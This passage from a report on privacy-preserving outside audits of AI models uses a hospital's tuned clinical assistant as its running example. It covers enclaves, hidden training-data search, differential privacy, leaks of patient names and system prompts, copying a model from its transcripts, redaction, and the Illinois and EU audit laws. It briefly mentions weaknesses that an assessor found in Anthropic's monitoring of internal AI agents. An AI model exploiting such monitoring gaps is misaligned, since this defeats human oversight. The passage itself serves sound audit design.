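or 262 MB for a 1,000-token answer. The hospital's whole adapter is only about 170 MB. An exit that lets raw internal states through would therefore offer little protection. One that releases only the refusal margin, as a single number per prompt, would give the assessor most of what it needs for that question.

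A trial of a similar design suggests that the computing overhead is manageable. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a trial run on their own company's enclave platform by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, together with a tool from UK AISI that copies out the model's internal states. Enclave protection slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the tool attached.

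Those figures leave out the slowdown from the tool itself. In another set of timings, an ordinary unprotected run took 0.445 seconds, a run with the tool took 1.567 seconds, and a run with both the tool and the enclave took 2.168 seconds. Looking inside a protected model therefore took nearly five times as long as running an unprotected one. Most of the slowdown comes from switching off the bundling of instructions to the graphics card, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better tool could keep bundling on for most layers.

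### Searching training data without reading it

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how an outside evaluator searched a private training set hosted by EleutherAI. The set had more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, plus a non-public collection from UK AISI with a lot of sensitive biology.

As in the 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic, the evaluator wrote its code using mock files, and EleutherAI reviewed the code before running it on the real documents. EleutherAI then inspected the results and released only a summary, so the evaluator never read the documents.

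The search looked for three fairly harmless biological agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones. It ranked a document highly if a search term appeared often in it but rarely in the rest of the collection.

| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

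The procedure worked, but the search missed 43% of the relevant influenza documents, and nearly nine in ten of the documents it flagged for RSV were false alarms. The partners could calculate these figures because they already knew which documents were sensitive. An assessor normally wouldn't know this, so OpenMined advises measuring a search's accuracy before running it on hidden data. The evaluator also had no strong proof that the host had run the approved code on the promised documents. OpenMined leaves providing such proof for future work.

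The hospital could use the same procedure to let an assessor count the patients whose names remain in its training letters. But even counts can reveal private facts. Suppose the assessor asks how many patients' letters mention HIV and gets 31, then asks the same question leaving out one particular patient and gets 30. The assessor now knows that this patient's letters mention HIV.

The hospital could prevent this with differential privacy, the method that Urania uses:

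reported count = true count + noise, where the noise has scale 1/ε

A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. If ε is 0.5 and the noise follows the Laplace distribution, as is usual for this method, 95% of reported counts fall within 6 of the truth. An error of 6 hardly matters if 1,200 names remain, but it makes 30 and 31 very hard to tell apart, and a reported count is nearly useless when the true count is 3.

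The hospital also has to limit the number of questions. If the assessor could ask both questions 100 times, with fresh noise each time, the averages would reveal the difference. Counting patients works better than counting letters, because one patient may have ten letters, and hiding all ten would take ten times as much noise.

### What the answers themselves give away

Tuned models can repeat private details from their training data. When the Munich researchers tested for patients' names, they gave each model part of the original record. An assessor's prompts wouldn't contain that text, so leaks should be rarer in an ordinary safety test. But the Erlangen model gave its clinic director's name without any such text, so leaks can still happen.

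Before releasing any answers, the hospital can search them for every name, address and date of birth in its patient database, and for long runs of words that match the training letters. Neither search would catch a description such as "the mayor's wife, treated for breast cancer in March", so a person also has to read the answers before they are released.

An answer can also quote the system prompt. This does little harm if the assessor already has the prompt under a confidentiality agreement, but publishing the transcript would also show it to users.

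A model's answers can also help someone imitate it. A file of 10,000 prompts and full answers would have about two-thirds as many examples as the Erlangen training set, and anyone who had it could use it to tune the same public base model. The copy might write much like the original without containing any of the hospital's weights, so the contract should forbid training on the transcripts and set a date for deleting them.

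### Counting the bits

A rough way to compare releases is to calculate the most information each could hold. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, from 0.0 to 100.0, so it carries at most

log₂(1,001) ≈ 10 bits

Twelve of them, one for each AILuminate category, carry about 120 bits, or 15 bytes. A full answer carries far more. The hospital's base model picks each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, which is 17 bits per token. For 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, the total is

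10,000 × 1,000 × 17 = 170 million bits ≈ 21 MB

| Release | Most it could hold | Share of the 16 GB model | Share of a 170 MB adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve percentages | 15 bytes | Practically none | Practically none |
| 100 full answers | 0.2 MB | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 full answers | 21 MB | 0.13% | 12% |
| All internal states for one answer | 262 MB | 1.6% | 154% |

The 170 MB adapter uses r = 32. With r = 4, it would take up about 21 MB, the same as the 10,000 answers.

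The real amounts are much smaller than these upper bounds. Ordinary prose is so predictable that it might carry only two or three bits per token, which would reduce the 21 MB to about 3 MB. Most of that would describe the invented patients in the prompts and reveal little about the weights. Nobody could rebuild the adapter just by unpacking the transcripts. Still, transcripts that are tiny compared with a whole model can be large compared with an adapter, so releasing all of them is riskier for an owner whose only secret is an adapter than for a company protecting an entire model.

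The number of bits also doesn't measure how much harm they can do. The sentence "Mrs Huber has HIV" takes 17 bytes, about the same as the twelve percentages.

### Deciding what may leave

The safest release is a single verdict, which is all that Microsoft's automatic check keeps, but it is also the least useful.

| What leaves | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Deciding whether to release the model | Nobody can find the fault or check the judge |
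| Score for each category | Finding weak areas and comparing versions | Nobody can see what went wrong |
| Selected transcripts | Understanding failures and checking some labels | Someone has to remove private details, and the selection may mislead |
| All transcripts | Full diagnosis and rescoring with another judge | The greatest exposure of patients and the adapter |

For the hospital, category scores and about 100 transcripts are probably the best compromise. Both sides should fix the selection rule before the test, or the hospital could pick flattering examples. They might agree on 50 random failures and 50 random passes. Doctors would then replace any private details and mark each replacement, so the assessor knows where the text was changed.

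The assessor could also read everything inside the hospital and leave with only its scores and approved notes. Large developers have begun to allow something similar. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Working on the owner's premises doesn't guarantee deep access, however: METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident but couldn't query the model involved.

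A language model could replace the visiting reader. *Auditor in a box* discusses putting a trusted model in a protected environment, where it reads both sides' secrets and reports only an agreed result. The assessor could learn how many letters misreport a patient's consent without seeing any of them. But the model would answer only the questions people thought to ask, and it makes mistakes like any other judge.

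Query limits reduce what an assessor can collect, but they also weaken the test. If the hospital allows 500 prompts instead of 2,000, a result with no failures rules out only failure rates above 0.6%, instead of 0.15%. The owner can also insist on approving each computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that both sides had this power in the 2024 rehearsal. An owner can use it to block questions that are awkward as well as those that are intrusive, so the report should list every refusal.

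Adding noise to a safety score protects patients' privacy less than adding it to a count. Removing one patient from a count changes it by one, but removing one patient's letters from the training data could in principle change many of the model's answers. A little noise on the final score therefore gives no firm guarantee of privacy. The hospital would have to add noise during training to get one, which usually makes the model worse. Noise on the score also hides real changes. If it typically moves the score by a percentage point, an assessor couldn't reliably detect a rise in unsafe answers from 8% to 8.5%.

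With every restriction, the public must also take more on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest giving full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving outsiders a summary or redacted version. In the paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that the owner be able to remove only sensitive information, and that the assessor keep editorial control and say whether any removal affects the conclusions. The neighbouring clinic could then accept a redacted report, because the assessor, rather than the hospital, would have vouched that the redactions didn't hide a failure.

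### Who has to accept an outside audit

In 2026, Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, the first US law requiring outside audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

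To address the conflict over access, the law gives the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read the materials on site. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, so it doesn't necessarily include new safety tests of a model. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards.

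The hospital is far below the computing threshold. Even at the cards' full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, Meta's 1.3 million hours of graphics-processor time for the base model come to

1.3 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations

or about a twentieth of the threshold, and the hospital's own tuning adds almost nothing. The position is less clear for a very large company that tunes someone else's frontier model. An earlier bill text from the Illinois General Assembly adds the computing for later fine-tuning to that of the original training, but it doesn't plainly say whether such a company becomes a frontier developer. It should ask a lawyer.

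European rules treat general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems separately, as Hurel and colleagues explain. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate those models. The voluntary code of practice commits signatories to giving qualified outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the word. AI systems for high-risk uses need a conformity assessment, which either the provider or an approved outside body carries out, depending on the system.

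Most firms that tune a model fall outside the first set of rules. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The hospital's tuning used a tiny fraction of that. The second set could still apply, depending on what the assistant does. Software that recommends treatment could well count as high-risk, but software that drafts letters for a doctor to check may not. European data protection law applies to the patient letters in either case.

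Audit laws for frontier developers may still affect their customers. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the Illinois law is likely to change suppliers' contracts and the checks buyers make. A hospital that rents a frontier model could ask for the published audit summary, but it would cover the supplier's own practices and wouldn't replace a test of the hospital's tuned model.
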